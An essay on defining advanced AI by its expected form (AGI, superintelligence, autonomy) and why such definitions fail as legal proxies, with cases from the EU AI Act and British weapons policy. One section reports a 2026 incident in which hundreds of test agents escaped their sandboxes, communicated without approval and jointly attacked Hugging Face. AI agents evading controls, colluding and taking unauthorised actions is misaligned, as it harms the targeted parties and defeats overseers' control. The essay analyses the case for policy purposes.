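# Defining advanced AI by its anticipated form: the problems for policy, and the alternatives

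## What does it mean to define advanced AI by its anticipated form?

A form-based definition of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) identifies a system by the design or kind of mind people expect it to have, such as one that is general rather than specialised, autonomous, human-like, or smarter than any person. The two best-known terms are "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence", AI that far surpasses them. Both terms come from research and philosophy but now appear in company charters and draft laws, where the wording of a definition can determine who must obey a rule.

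The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its usual definition in the research literature: an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Nearly every word describes a future kind of mind. "Intellect" implies a thinker rather than a tool, though Bostrom allowed for an intellect made up of many smaller ones. "Greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" sets the threshold well above human ability without specifying how far. "Virtually all domains" requires generality, so a program that designed nerve agents better than any living chemist, but could do nothing else, would not qualify. The definition does not cover how anyone would build such an intellect, what it would do to an economy, or whom it might hurt.

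AGI has no equally standard definition. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists about twenty in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023). One requires only that a system achieve a variety of goals in a variety of settings, without comparing it to people. Another requires AI that can solve almost every task a person can. Yet another requires an agent with a vastly more accurate model of the world than a human has, wherever competition over resources is at stake. Most of the definitions describe a system with broad abilities at about the human level.

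### Four ways to pick out advanced AI

Form is one of several features that can be used to define advanced AI. Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorted them by the feature each one is based on.

| Group, with Maas's label | What the definition picks out | Example | Meaning of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form ("essence-based") | The design or kind of mind | Superintelligence | An intellect far beyond people in nearly every domain |
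| Development pathway ("development-based") | The technical route to the system | Whole-brain emulation | Software that models the workings of a brain in fine detail |
| Social effect ("sociotechnical-change-based") | The change in society | Transformative AI | AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Dangerous capability ("risk-based") | A specific ability with grave consequences | Frontier AI model, in one of its senses | A highly capable model that could, for instance, design chemical weapons or evade human control |

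The capability group is broader than the word "dangerous" suggests because it also includes conscious machines and AI judges. In the form group, some definitions depend on whether the machine really thinks, as with the older term "strong AI". Others depend on its autonomy, likeness to people or generality, and the most ambitious combine generality with human or superhuman performance.

The table sorts definitions, so the same term can fall in more than one row. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Maas places that definition under social effect because it measures economic competitiveness. "Frontier model" falls under development pathways when defined by the computing power used in training, and under capabilities when defined by the harm it could enable. One definition of "machine superintelligence" combines form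 and effect by requiring that the system greatly outstrip human thinking and be able to bring about revolutionary economic advances at unusual speed. To tell whether a bill that uses "AGI" or "superintelligence" relies on form, one therefore has to read how it defines the term.

### Terms for systems that already exist

Some form-based terms describe things people use every day. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and they or others can adapt it to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A general-purpose AI system can do a range of distinct tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. Both terms describe form because they distinguish systems by their generality.

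Maas nevertheless judges terms such as "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" more usable than AGI or superintelligence. Versions of these systems exist, and policymakers already use the terms (the EU AI Act has a legal category of general-purpose AI models). The terms also fit the way the industry works, because one company builds a model, others build products on top of it, and a law can give each of them different duties. The terms don't limit how capable a system can be, and a drafter who wants to cover only the strongest systems can write "highly capable foundation model" and still use words policymakers know.

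Much of the trouble with defining advanced AI by its anticipated form comes from describing something that nobody can yet inspect. People do not agree on any existing example of AGI or superintelligence. Writing in 2023, Maas took both terms to refer to systems that did not yet exist, but noted that some people thought AGI was in a sense already here. There is no such dispute about whether foundation models exist. An official cannot easily enforce a duty that begins when a type of AI arrives if informed people disagree about whether it has arrived.

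### What a definition is for

Bostrom's definition can still be a good one, depending on what someone wants to do with it. Maas distinguishes three purposes: building advanced AI, studying it and regulating it.

Scientists who want to build advanced AI need a definition that identifies their field and its long-term goal. "AI that can do almost everything a person can" gives them a clear enough general direction. Since no one has to rule on whether they are getting closer, they can argue about it for decades, and the argument may even be productive.

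The term "transformative AI" suits people who study the effects of AI because it defines a system by how much it changes society, rather than by what kind of mind it has. Their choice of definition still affects their findings. Murdick and colleagues, whose work Maas cites, found that the definition of AI research an analyst adopts changes the metrics for comparing countries, and therefore the judgement of which country is ahead.

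A regulator needs a way to sort cases, preferably before any damage occurs. The researcher's definition fails here because it comes with no procedure for deciding whether a given product meets it. The economist's fails because nobody can know that a model has transformed society until it has spread through the economy, and by then a rule about its release is of little use. Maas thinks regulators are usually better off with definitions by impact or capability, though he allows that a rule aimed at one particular technique can sensibly name it.

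Policymakers seem to lean the other way. A study by Krafft and colleagues, which Maas also cites, found that AI researchers favour definitions based on technical functions, while policymakers more often use definitions based on human-like performance. The study concerned definitions of AI in general, so it is only suggestive about AGI. Still, human resemblance seems to appeal most to policymakers, even though it is hard to test for and they have the greatest need for a testable definition.

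In many jurisdictions, judges read a legal term according to its ordinary meaning, and the ordinary meaning of "frontier AI" or "transformative AI" may differ from what specialists mean by it. The ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" is presumably influenced by films.

### What a legal definition has to do

Lawyers have thought about good definitions for much longer than they have thought about AI. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, drew on that experience to set out requirements for a definition of AI in law. There are six:

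- It is not over-inclusive: it does not cover things outside the purpose of the rule.
- It is not under-inclusive: it does not miss things within that purpose.
- It is precise, so that a reader can tell which cases fall inside it.
- It is understandable to the people who must obey it.
- It is practicable, meaning that companies and officials can apply it with the means they have.
- It is flexible enough to survive changes in the technology.

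Maas adds to these a requirement from the later debate about advanced AI, that developers should be able to tell in advance whether the definition will cover a model, ideally before releasing or even building it. He also warns that the criteria remain contested and conflict with one another. For example, a precise numerical threshold may be out of date in two years, but replacing it with a more lasting phrase like "highly capable" would leave it largely unclear which models are covered.

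Schuett concluded that existing definitions of AI do not meet the most important of his requirements. He advised lawmakers to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" to set the scope of a law, and to name the specific risks the law is meant to reduce.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence meets some of the criteria on the same list but not others. It is easy to understand, it is unlikely to cover trivial software, and it should survive technical change because it isn't tied to any technique. But it misses the nerve-agent designer, "virtually all domains" has no clear boundary, and no official could run tests across every domain of interest. A company halfway through training a model would also have no reliable way to tell whether the finished model would qualify. Bostrom was not drafting a statute, but these flaws become a problem when someone uses his wording in one.

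### Sundials, calculators and a 1960s chatbot

*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Paul Weitzel, offers evidence that drafters often define AI too broadly. Weitzel examined one hundred laws, national strategies and international agreements from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, and coded their definitions of AI by hand, word by word. Thirty-two of the documents did not define AI. By his count, a quarter of the jurisdictions define it so broadly that a sundial would qualify.

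Read literally, common definitions of AI could include a sundial. An Australian government paper defines AI as an "engineered system". The dictionary defines engineering as designing and building something using scientific principles, and the makers of sundials used astronomy. Another common element is that the system "infers" an output from an input. A sundial turns the angle of the sun into the hour, just as a mercury thermometer turns the motion of molecules into a temperature. Other elements do little to narrow the definition. "Varying levels of autonomy" sets no minimum, and almost any working device produces outputs that "influence physical or virtual environments".

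The drafters of the EU AI Act saw the danger and added an explanation that inference "transcends basic data processing". Weitzel replies with a result from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who showed that a machine that only reads, writes and moves along a paper tape, following a list of rules, can in principle carry out any computation that any computer can. On that view, even the largest language model is basic data processing, repeated an enormous number of times.

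A judge is unlikely to call a sundial AI, and the example works mainly as ridicule. Weitzel makes the same point about the same quarter of jurisdictions with an electronic device, a dollar-store calculator. His more worrying case is a hiring app for outdoor workers that cannot function without data from a weather app. EU law treats hiring as a high-risk use of AI. None of the policies he reviewed defines "system", so a court could conceivably have to decide whether the weather app is part of the hiring system and falls under the same rules, even if its owner has never heard of the hiring app.

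These are definitions of AI in general, and most don't try to single out AGI, but they draw on the same features. By Weitzel's count, 54 mention autonomy or decision-making, 46 mention learning or adapting, and 36 mention some likeness to humans. He is especially critical of the last feature. He argues that policymakers want to regulate AI because it is powerful, and that human likeness is a poor proxy for power. A proxy is a feature that a rule uses in place of what it actually aims to regulate.

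His example is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s to converse like a therapist. ELIZA looked for keywords and applied fixed rules. If a user typed "mother", it would respond with a question about their family. Its script filled a page and a half, and it ran on a computer with less processing power than a modern sprinkler controller. Yet many people thought it was intelligent, including some who knew what it was. A definition based on human likeness could therefore include ELIZA and exclude a powerful machine whose abilities are unlike ours.

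Weitzel concedes that a definition covering anything at or above human intelligence will not leave out superhuman systems merely because they are unlike people. That seems right, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which uses people as a floor, avoids much of the ELIZA problem for this reason. However, it still leaves out a system that is superhuman in one dangerous respect and mediocre in the rest.

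What counts as "human-level" AI may also change. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, sceptics called it a "quick moron" that merely calculated faster. Researchers use the term "AI effect" for the way people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Weitzel cites an experiment by Santoro and Monin in which some participants read about recent advances in AI and others read about trees. Those who had read about AI then rated attributes that machines lack as more essential to being human. The experiment measured ideas of humanity rather than of intelligence, so it supports the point only indirectly. But if opinion shifts in this way, a legal threshold at "human level" will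 be hard to keep fixed.

### The charge against form-based terms

Maas credits form-based terms with five benefits, including familiarity and a longer planning horizon, and does not conclude that anyone should abandon them. He also identifies six drawbacks. First, familiar terms carry cultural baggage and associations with particular agendas, which can mislead or politicise policymaking. Second, vocabulary changes, as when "strong AI" gave way to "AGI", so an analysis that rests on one anticipated form may soon be obsolete. Third, terms for future systems strike many people as speculative, which delays action, and strike others as prophecy, which makes the systems seem inevitable and crowds out the question of whether to build them. Fourth, people use the terms inconsistently and interchangeably, which makes it hard to write duties that cover neither too much nor too little. Fifth, there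 is no settled way to measure whether a system has become general, autonomous or human-like, and the benchmarks researchers use instead may not track those traits. Sixth, focusing on whether a system has achieved a particular form can miss what matters for the law, because serious harm may come from systems that are neither fully general nor like a human mind.

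## What do such definitions assume about future systems?

The familiar definitions of AGI and superintelligence contain four predictions, leaving aside autonomy, which raises separate problems: that the danger will come from one self-contained system, that the human mind is the right measure of that system, that there is a single threshold to cross, and that the system will be built. Someone can hold all of these views knowingly and for good reasons, but a drafter who borrows the wording also adopts the predictions, and may write duties that make sense only if they come true.

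### One self-contained system

In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a comparison between one machine and one man. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) points out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence parallels Good's. The scenario that made Bostrom's work famous centres on a single agent that has a goal, plans how to reach it and resists attempts to switch it off.

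If the danger comes from a single system, the sensible policy is to regulate that system. Officials test it before release, the developer keeps it in a closed environment until it passes, and everyone knows what the rules apply to.

Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought this picture relied too heavily on biology. Animals are separate individuals that exist continuously, learn from their own experience and pursue goals in the world. He argued that writers on advanced AI had assumed software would share these traits, without noticing that it need not have any of them. For example, a company can pool driving data from millions of cars, train one program on it, copy the program to every car and replace it a month later, and no part of this system grows up and learns as an animal does.

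Drexler's alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task for a client. One translates, another designs aircraft, another looks for faults in the designs, and another predicts whether people would approve of a proposal. Some develop new services. Together they could do whatever people might want a superintelligence to do, although no single system would need broad goals. In Drexler's standard example, a superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends once it has translated a text, so it has no reason to make long-term plans.

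He also rejected the common view that enough of these systems would add up to one agent anyway. There is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into a single goal, and someone who distrusts one agent can consult its competitor. He claimed that developers could readily prevent collusion, for instance by using fixed programs that cannot negotiate or adapt to one another. Still, he expected unintended "perverse interactions" among services to be routine, and he wanted more research on how to stop groups of them from behaving like agents.

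One objection is that the industry took a different route. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Drexler neglected foundation models and left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. In practice, companies adapt a small number of general models to many tasks. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler conceded that language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated, but he thought his abstract account of how people develop and organise AI still fitted quite well. Both points seem partly right. Good's definition combined generality and unity in one machine, but a company can run a single general model as a thousand separate agents.

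That was roughly the situation in July 2026, when a real incident tested both pictures. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach of part of its systems. The first reports suggested a single culprit. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quoted the company as blaming "an autonomous AI agent system".

The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. The company had been testing them on hacking tasks, each in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to cut a program off from everything else. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents communicated without approval between 7 and 13 July. They exchanged about 70,000 messages and files, according to TechCentral.ie's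 *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected something much smaller, perhaps a few agents that had each escaped separately, or one agent that had started several others.

The assumption that advanced AI will be a single agent fits this incident poorly. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that the agents pursued goals none could have reached alone, so an evaluator who tested one agent by itself would have learned little about what 700 could do. A rule about "a system" would also have needed to specify whether it meant the underlying model, one running agent or the whole group. This is the same puzzle as Weitzel's hiring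 app and weather app, with much more at stake.

Bostrom's definition may still fit this case if the group itself was the agent. Its members shared aims and worked in teams, and his wording leaves room for a collective intellect. But a regulator has to decide beforehand what counts as one system, and this reading leaves that open until after the event.

Drexler's predictions also held up only in part. He was right to expect many systems and perverse interactions between them, but he also described collusion as fragile and easy to disrupt. OpenAI's agents obtained internet access and a way to communicate with each other, though the company had enabled neither. His defenders can fairly object that these agents were not services in his sense, since they could adapt and negotiate and were not fixed programs with one short job each. But his reassurance then holds only if companies build AI the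 way he recommended, and he accepted that people will want systems that plan and act in the world.

### The human mind as the yardstick

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* puts his list next to the later "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Bostrom's phrase "the cognitive performance of humans" is more abstract, but he also measures machines against humans.

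This yardstick suggests that rules should become stricter as systems come closer to matching people at all kinds of tasks, and that systems that still fail at ordinary human tasks can be regulated later.

Suppose a regulator counts an AI system as advanced if it beats human experts in at least ninety of a hundred fields. One system wins in ninety-one, none of which could be used to do serious harm. Another wins in only twelve, but one of those is breaking into computer networks. The rule covers the harmless system and misses the dangerous one. Lowering the threshold to twelve would cover the dangerous system, but also a great many harmless ones. No threshold works well, because the score adds up abilities, while the danger depends on the worst thing the system can do.

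Real systems are uneven in this way. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a much more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model from that year which could search the web and use software tools. It would play superhuman chess by downloading and running a chess program, even though language models are mediocre players at best. It would also fail badly at many jobs in the real world. Given this "jaggedness", they expect AI to transform much of society long before any system is humanlike in every respect. A system that is weak at some tasks can still do harm through the tasks it does well.

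Drexler traces part of the problem to the word "intelligence". People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. Humans usually have both qualities together, so people use one word for both. Yet colleagues would still recognise a brilliant scientist's intelligence when she solved a problem, even if she could no longer form new memories. In software, learning and ability are normally separate, as a developer can train a model, freeze it and release it. Some people reserve "AGI" for a machine that picks up new skills the way humans do. That definition would exclude a frozen model, however much it had learned about toxins before its release.

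The comparison with one person also leaves out copying. A human expert takes decades to train and can be in only one place, but a developer with a trained model can make another expert by copying files. A system that is only as good as a competent human at some harmful task may therefore be far more dangerous than that person.

Drexler's examples of risky humanlike skill include XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to form supportive emotional relationships with users and to keep conversations going as long as possible. He judged that it did this very well. Such a chatbot would fail the coffee test, but its makers would have no reason to care, because it only needs to be good company to absorb a great deal of human attention.

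Comparing AI with humans still has some merits. Matching human abilities has been a stated aim of AI researchers since Turing's work in 1950, so the comparison reflects what they are trying to build. Drexler grants that humanlike abilities carry special risks, because a system that acts flexibly among people and objects could compete on battlefields or interfere in politics. Human performance is also a useful reference point for a single ability. Most security measures are designed for human attackers, so if a program hacks better than the best human hackers, a regulator knows that those measures may fail.

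This defence supports comparing systems with people one ability at a time, but it gives no reason to wait until a system beats people at nearly everything, which is the requirement that makes AGI *general*.

### A single threshold

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" implies a threshold between ordinary AI and AGI. People who think that crossing it will change everything tend to want the government either to get there first, through a national effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, or to stop everyone just short of it.

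Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no such line. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The explosion made it obvious that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed world politics at once. They expect AGI to bring neither an obvious sign of success nor an immediate change of that kind.

The reception of o3 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about visibility. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while other people saw marginal improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that these people had different kinds of work in mind. A model with broad abilities still has to be made into a useful product for each line of work, and the amount of development needed varies enormously.

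On the immediate effect, they note that electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread, because firms had to develop products, train staff and reorganise. Even in the Industrial Revolution annual growth averaged below 3 per cent, and it was remarkable because it continued for decades. They conclude that if a company declares tomorrow that it has built AGI, the declaration is "not an actionable event", meaning that it gives officials nothing in particular to do. The people running a Manhattan Project for AGI would have no way to know when they had finished, or how much more money they needed.

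Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to fears of a catastrophe depends on distinguishing capability, a system's capacity to solve given tasks correctly, from power, its ability to change the world around it. They think Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, mixes the two in his definition of "powerful AI", which lists abilities such as proving unsolved theorems alongside things like ordering materials and giving directions to people. Writing a proof is a capability, but a system can order materials only if someone has given it an account and a budget. Since people decide what to permit, Narayanan and Kapoor think no level of capability makes losing control inevitable.

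The Hugging Face incident partly counts against this. OpenAI had not given its agents internet access or a way to communicate with one another. By OpenAI's own account, in TechCentral.ie, the agents worked around the technical controls and took dangerous actions "that no human directed". Their capability gave them power that nobody had granted. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had simply built an insecure environment. The company's remedies, which include tighter limits on internet access, more isolated sandboxes and closer monitoring, fit that reading. But their argument requires people to build secure environments for AI of *any* capability, which is harder to take for granted after the events of July 2026.

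Those who expect AI to automate AI research raise a different challenge. Good originally argued that a machine that surpassed people in all intellectual activities would design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines would then design even better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". On this view a threshold does exist, and a government that waits for the economic effects will act too late.

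Drexler reached a similar conclusion without Good's machine. He reasoned as follows:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research, bit by bit.

Better tools help to produce still better tools, and this feedback loop operates across the whole industry rather than inside one machine that rewrites itself. The early steps are gradual, and some are already routine, but the later ones could be fast.

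Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the loop would run away. AI was already doing a significant part of AI research when they wrote, and they expected other things to hold progress back, such as the need to collect data from people and the physical world, the cost of computing, and researchers' habit of crowding into popular ideas. But they admit that they could be wrong and that self-improvement might bring sudden jumps, so they want early-warning systems. Much depends on whether AI can speed up the slowest steps in AI research, because if one essential step still takes a year, the whole process will take at least a year even if every other step becomes instant.

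This disagreement matters less for drafting a definition than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a system could count as AGI without being close to recursive self-improvement, or the reverse. Drexler's loop could start with a collection of specialised tools and no AGI. So even someone convinced that a sharp change is coming should watch what share of AI research AI is doing and how quickly that share is growing, rather than whether anyone has built AGI.

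### The system will come

OpenAI's charter defines AGI within its statement of the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That mission assumes that AGI will exist, as do debates about which country will get it first.

Critics call this technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adjust. Concern about this belief underlies Maas's warning, in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, that such terms can crowd out the question of whether to build the systems. When that question is neglected, so is the question of whether to build something else, such as Drexler's services. The remaining policies help society adapt, for example by retraining workers, hardening infrastructure and staying ahead of rivals.

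*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) makes this criticism much more forcefully. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argue that executives and investors describe AGI as the inevitable goal of technology because doing so attracts money and makes present-day problems look temporary. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's climate emissions on the grounds that AGI would solve climate change, which implies that there is little point in restraint now.

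They also claim that promises of AGI have shaped policy. One of their examples is Stargate, an enormous investment in AI infrastructure announced alongside President Trump in January 2025. The evidence for this example is good, because one of the investors, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, said at the press conference that AGI was "coming very, very soon". Their other example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later struck out. They give less evidence that promises of AGI influenced the ban.

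The charge of determinism does not depend on Hanna and Bender's scorn for the technology. They describe ChatGPT as a program that is good at one thing, predicting words from other words, and that description looks inadequate given what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But people may choose not to build something even if it is feasible. If anything, the charge is more pressing if AGI is feasible, because people then have a real choice that the term can obscure.

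In a 2025 paper that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related demand, that researchers stop treating AGI as the north star of their field. This demand only makes sense if the field's goal is still open, and a research community can change its goal more easily than its members sometimes suggest.

Maas offers part of the defense of these terms. People can plan for something without being certain it will happen, as they do when they buy fire insurance, and the public can object to AI companies' goals only if there are words for those goals. A law prohibiting superintelligence would have to name it, but would not be accepting it as inevitable. Those who are still worried about the terms can use the ones Maas prefers, such as "general-purpose AI".

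This seems a good defence of the terms, but a weaker one of some clauses that use them. "No one may build AGI" doesn't assume that AGI will be built, whereas "When AGI arrives, the ministry shall convene a committee" does. The second clause also delays the committee until after the main decision, whether to build AGI, has been made.

### How a mistaken assumption becomes a failed rule

Any of these assumptions can be harmless in an essay, but in a law it determines who has to do what. Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for the way laws built on them fail. Lawmakers start with a goal, such as preventing some kind of harm. Officials can rarely observe the goal directly, so lawmakers write the rule around a proxy that officials can recognise and that seems to go along with the harm. Then the technology changes, or turns out to be different from what lawmakers had supposed, and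 the proxy and the goal diverge. The rule still applies to whatever its wording covers, so it may become wasteful or useless, or in bad cases work against its own purpose.

This is hard to avoid because when a technology is new, nobody understands its effects well enough to define it properly. By the time people do, a poor definition may already be in force and difficult to remove. Scholars of technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

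Maas's best illustration comes from the Cold War. The parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. As a proxy, they banned placing such weapons "in orbit", which matched the obvious threat of a bomb circling the Earth until it received a signal. The Soviet Union then developed the fractional orbital bombardment system, a rocket that would send a nuclear warhead along an orbital path but bring it down before it completed a circuit, so that it was never strictly in orbit. The treaty also forbids stationing these weapons in space "in any other manner", and a lawyer could have argued that this covered the system, but it's hard to describe a warhead as stationed in space when it is only passing through. The Soviet system was much the sort of weapon the parties had feared, and their main prohibition did not clearly cover it.

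The EU AI Act went through the same four steps. Its goal was to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems largely by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider had in mind. It classed software for ranking job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters. Intended purpose was a reasonable proxy while most AI products did one job.

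The developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single use in mind. The same model can rank job applicants and write birthday poems. Under the original scheme, the developer could have escaped the strict duties, although it knew the most about the model and had the most control over it. A small firm that built a hiring tool on the model would have carried those duties without being able to examine the model. The EU's member states and the European Parliament reworked the draft over the next two years. The final Act of 2024 has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, and further duties for providers of the most capable models, which it identifies partly by computing power.

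These cases support the criticism of form-based definitions only by analogy, because neither text defined a future AI. "In orbit" and "intended purpose" described things their drafters already knew. "Superintelligence" is plausibly more likely to fail as a proxy, because it is based on a guess, and even proxies based on familiar technology can fail within a few years. However, these two examples were chosen because they failed, so they cannot show how often such failures happen.

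The European case also gives some support to defining AI by its form. The proxy that failed was based on use, and lawmakers replaced it with a category defined by generality, which is a feature of form. They could do so with some confidence because the models were already on the market and anyone could look at them.

American law has closer parallels. Maas cites work by the legal scholar Ryan Calo on the rules that US authorities wrote for drones and self-driving cars in the early 2010s, when both were only beginning to appear. Some of the definitions covered too much and others too little, and lawmakers repealed some of the laws. The US government had similar trouble in the 1990s with export limits on fast computers, which it had to revise repeatedly. A national legislature can at least repeal or revise its laws. Changing the rules was even easier for the EU, because ChatGPT appeared in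 November 2022, while the Act was still a draft.

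## What goes wrong when a definition depends on autonomy?

People use the word "autonomous" in at least three ways. They may mean that a system acts without anyone approving each step, that it chooses its own goals, or that nobody could correct or stop it. The scope of a rule about autonomous systems therefore depends on which meaning its readers have in mind.

Official descriptions of AI contain all three meanings. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares how eleven documents, most of them from public bodies, describe "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks instead of only producing text or images. One of the documents comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. It describes AI that pursues complex goals without step-by-step instruction, but also warns that such AI might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data",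 which is closer to choosing goals. A Singaporean framework from 2020 has a category for AI with "full control without the option of human override".

A system can easily be autonomous in one of these senses and not in another. A robot vacuum cleaner finds its own way around the furniture, but its owner decided that the floor needed cleaning and can pick the machine up at any time. An artillery shell is beyond anyone's control once it has left the barrel, though it decides nothing. An AI scientist that devised its own research projects but waited for permission before every experiment would choose its goals and still be under tight control.

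Suppose a law requires a licence for any "autonomous" system that handles payments. A shop has an AI agent that refunds customers up to £50 without asking anyone. The shop set that task, and the manager can switch the agent off. If "autonomous" means acting without step-by-step approval, the shop needs a licence, and so perhaps does every bank that processes standing orders. If it means choosing goals, the shop doesn't need one, and probably few businesses, if any, would. If it means being beyond human control, a licence would be required only after people had lost the ability to stop the system. The shop's lawyer could argue in good faith for either of the last two readings, which would exempt the shop.

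### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

Governments have argued for more than a decade about what "autonomous" means when applied to weapons. Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of 2012, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that can attack without approval meets this test even if an operator can watch it and call off the attack, so an autonomous weapon can still be under control. How intelligent the weapon is makes no difference. The directive has to exclude mines by name, because a mine arguably selects its target when someone steps on it.

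The UK Ministry of Defence used a much more demanding definition, under which an autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". If an officer told such a weapon to keep a road open, it would understand why the road mattered and work out what to do about an ambulance. No weapon could do this. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, points out that the ministry itself admitted that perhaps none ever would.

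A drone may circle over an area until its sensors detect a certain type of radar, and then dive into it. The operator may not know which radar it will hit, or when. Such a drone is autonomous under the American definition but was not under the British one, because it only compares signals with a stored pattern and does not understand anyone's intent.

British ministers could therefore say they had "no plans to develop or acquire such weapons" while the ministry remained free to buy the drone. Article 36 thought such statements sounded progressive without constraining anything. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology that the ministry had adopted a non-technical meaning of "autonomous", related to free will. He said roboticists use the word for any robot that has sensors and is controlled only by a computer program.

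In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the British definition of "autonomous" "clearly out of step" with those of other countries. Other governments, including the United States, Norway and France, looked at how far people were involved rather than at what the machine could understand. The committee thought Britain could not take a full part in international talks while it used the word differently. According to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*, it gave the government eight months to bring the definition into line.

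This is an unusual case of governance misspecification because the definition failed from the start. The Outer Space Treaty's "in orbit" was at least a good proxy at first, but "higher-level intent" never matched any weapon. A ministry that wanted few constraints had little reason to object to that.

### Britain without a definition

The ministry changed its position slightly in a 2018 note on teams of humans and machines. It acknowledged that different groups use "autonomous" differently. In technical discussions the word might cover even simple mechanical devices, while in ethical and legal discussions it implies agency, and the ministry still held that no machine would qualify in that sense for the foreseeable future. But it also described a relative sense that it found "more useful". In this sense, autonomy is the capability to accomplish a particular task, and planners balance what the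 machine does against what people control directly. Article 36 considered this a subtle but significant change because it directed attention to the functions that people ought to keep.

Ministers were slower. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018) records a peer's complaint in November that the government's policy was still to wait for the outcome of expert talks at the UN.

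Five years later a second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, complained that Britain had no operational definition of autonomous weapons, meaning one that gives a test for deciding whether a weapon qualifies. The committee proposed definitions for two categories. "Fully" autonomous weapons would be able, once switched on, to find, choose and attack a target with lethal force without further action by the operator. "Partially" autonomous weapons would make some of their own decisions in critical functions such as identifying or intercepting a target.

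The government refused to adopt either, and the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) is unusually frank about why. Ministers feared that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some of the weapons, and they considered such a treaty a threat to British defence interests during Russia's war in Ukraine. This objection applies to any definition, however accurate. It also seems exaggerated, since the United States had used an official definition since 2012 without accepting a ban.

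The ministers' other reason was better. The committee's definitions concern what a weapon *can* do at one stage of its life, regardless of the controls at other stages. A naval gun with an automatic mode would count as autonomous even if the navy had locked that mode and never used it. Defining autonomy by how the navy uses the gun would instead make it an autonomous weapon whenever someone switched that mode on. Ministers preferred to speak of "meaningful human control" over a weapon's whole lifecycle, from its design to the reports officers write after an attack. This describes the duty well enough but doesn't specify which weapons it applies to.

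In April 2024, peers were still unsure what the government meant by "autonomous". One said in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) that the government apparently used NATO's definition, which left terms such as "desired", "goals" and "parameters" undefined. Christian Enemark, a professor who gave evidence to the UK Parliament, had the impression that officials preferred to talk about "AI-enabled" weapons. That term covers a different set of systems, because software that recommends targets to an officer is AI-enabled but need not be autonomous, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes.

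### A shared description and no treaty

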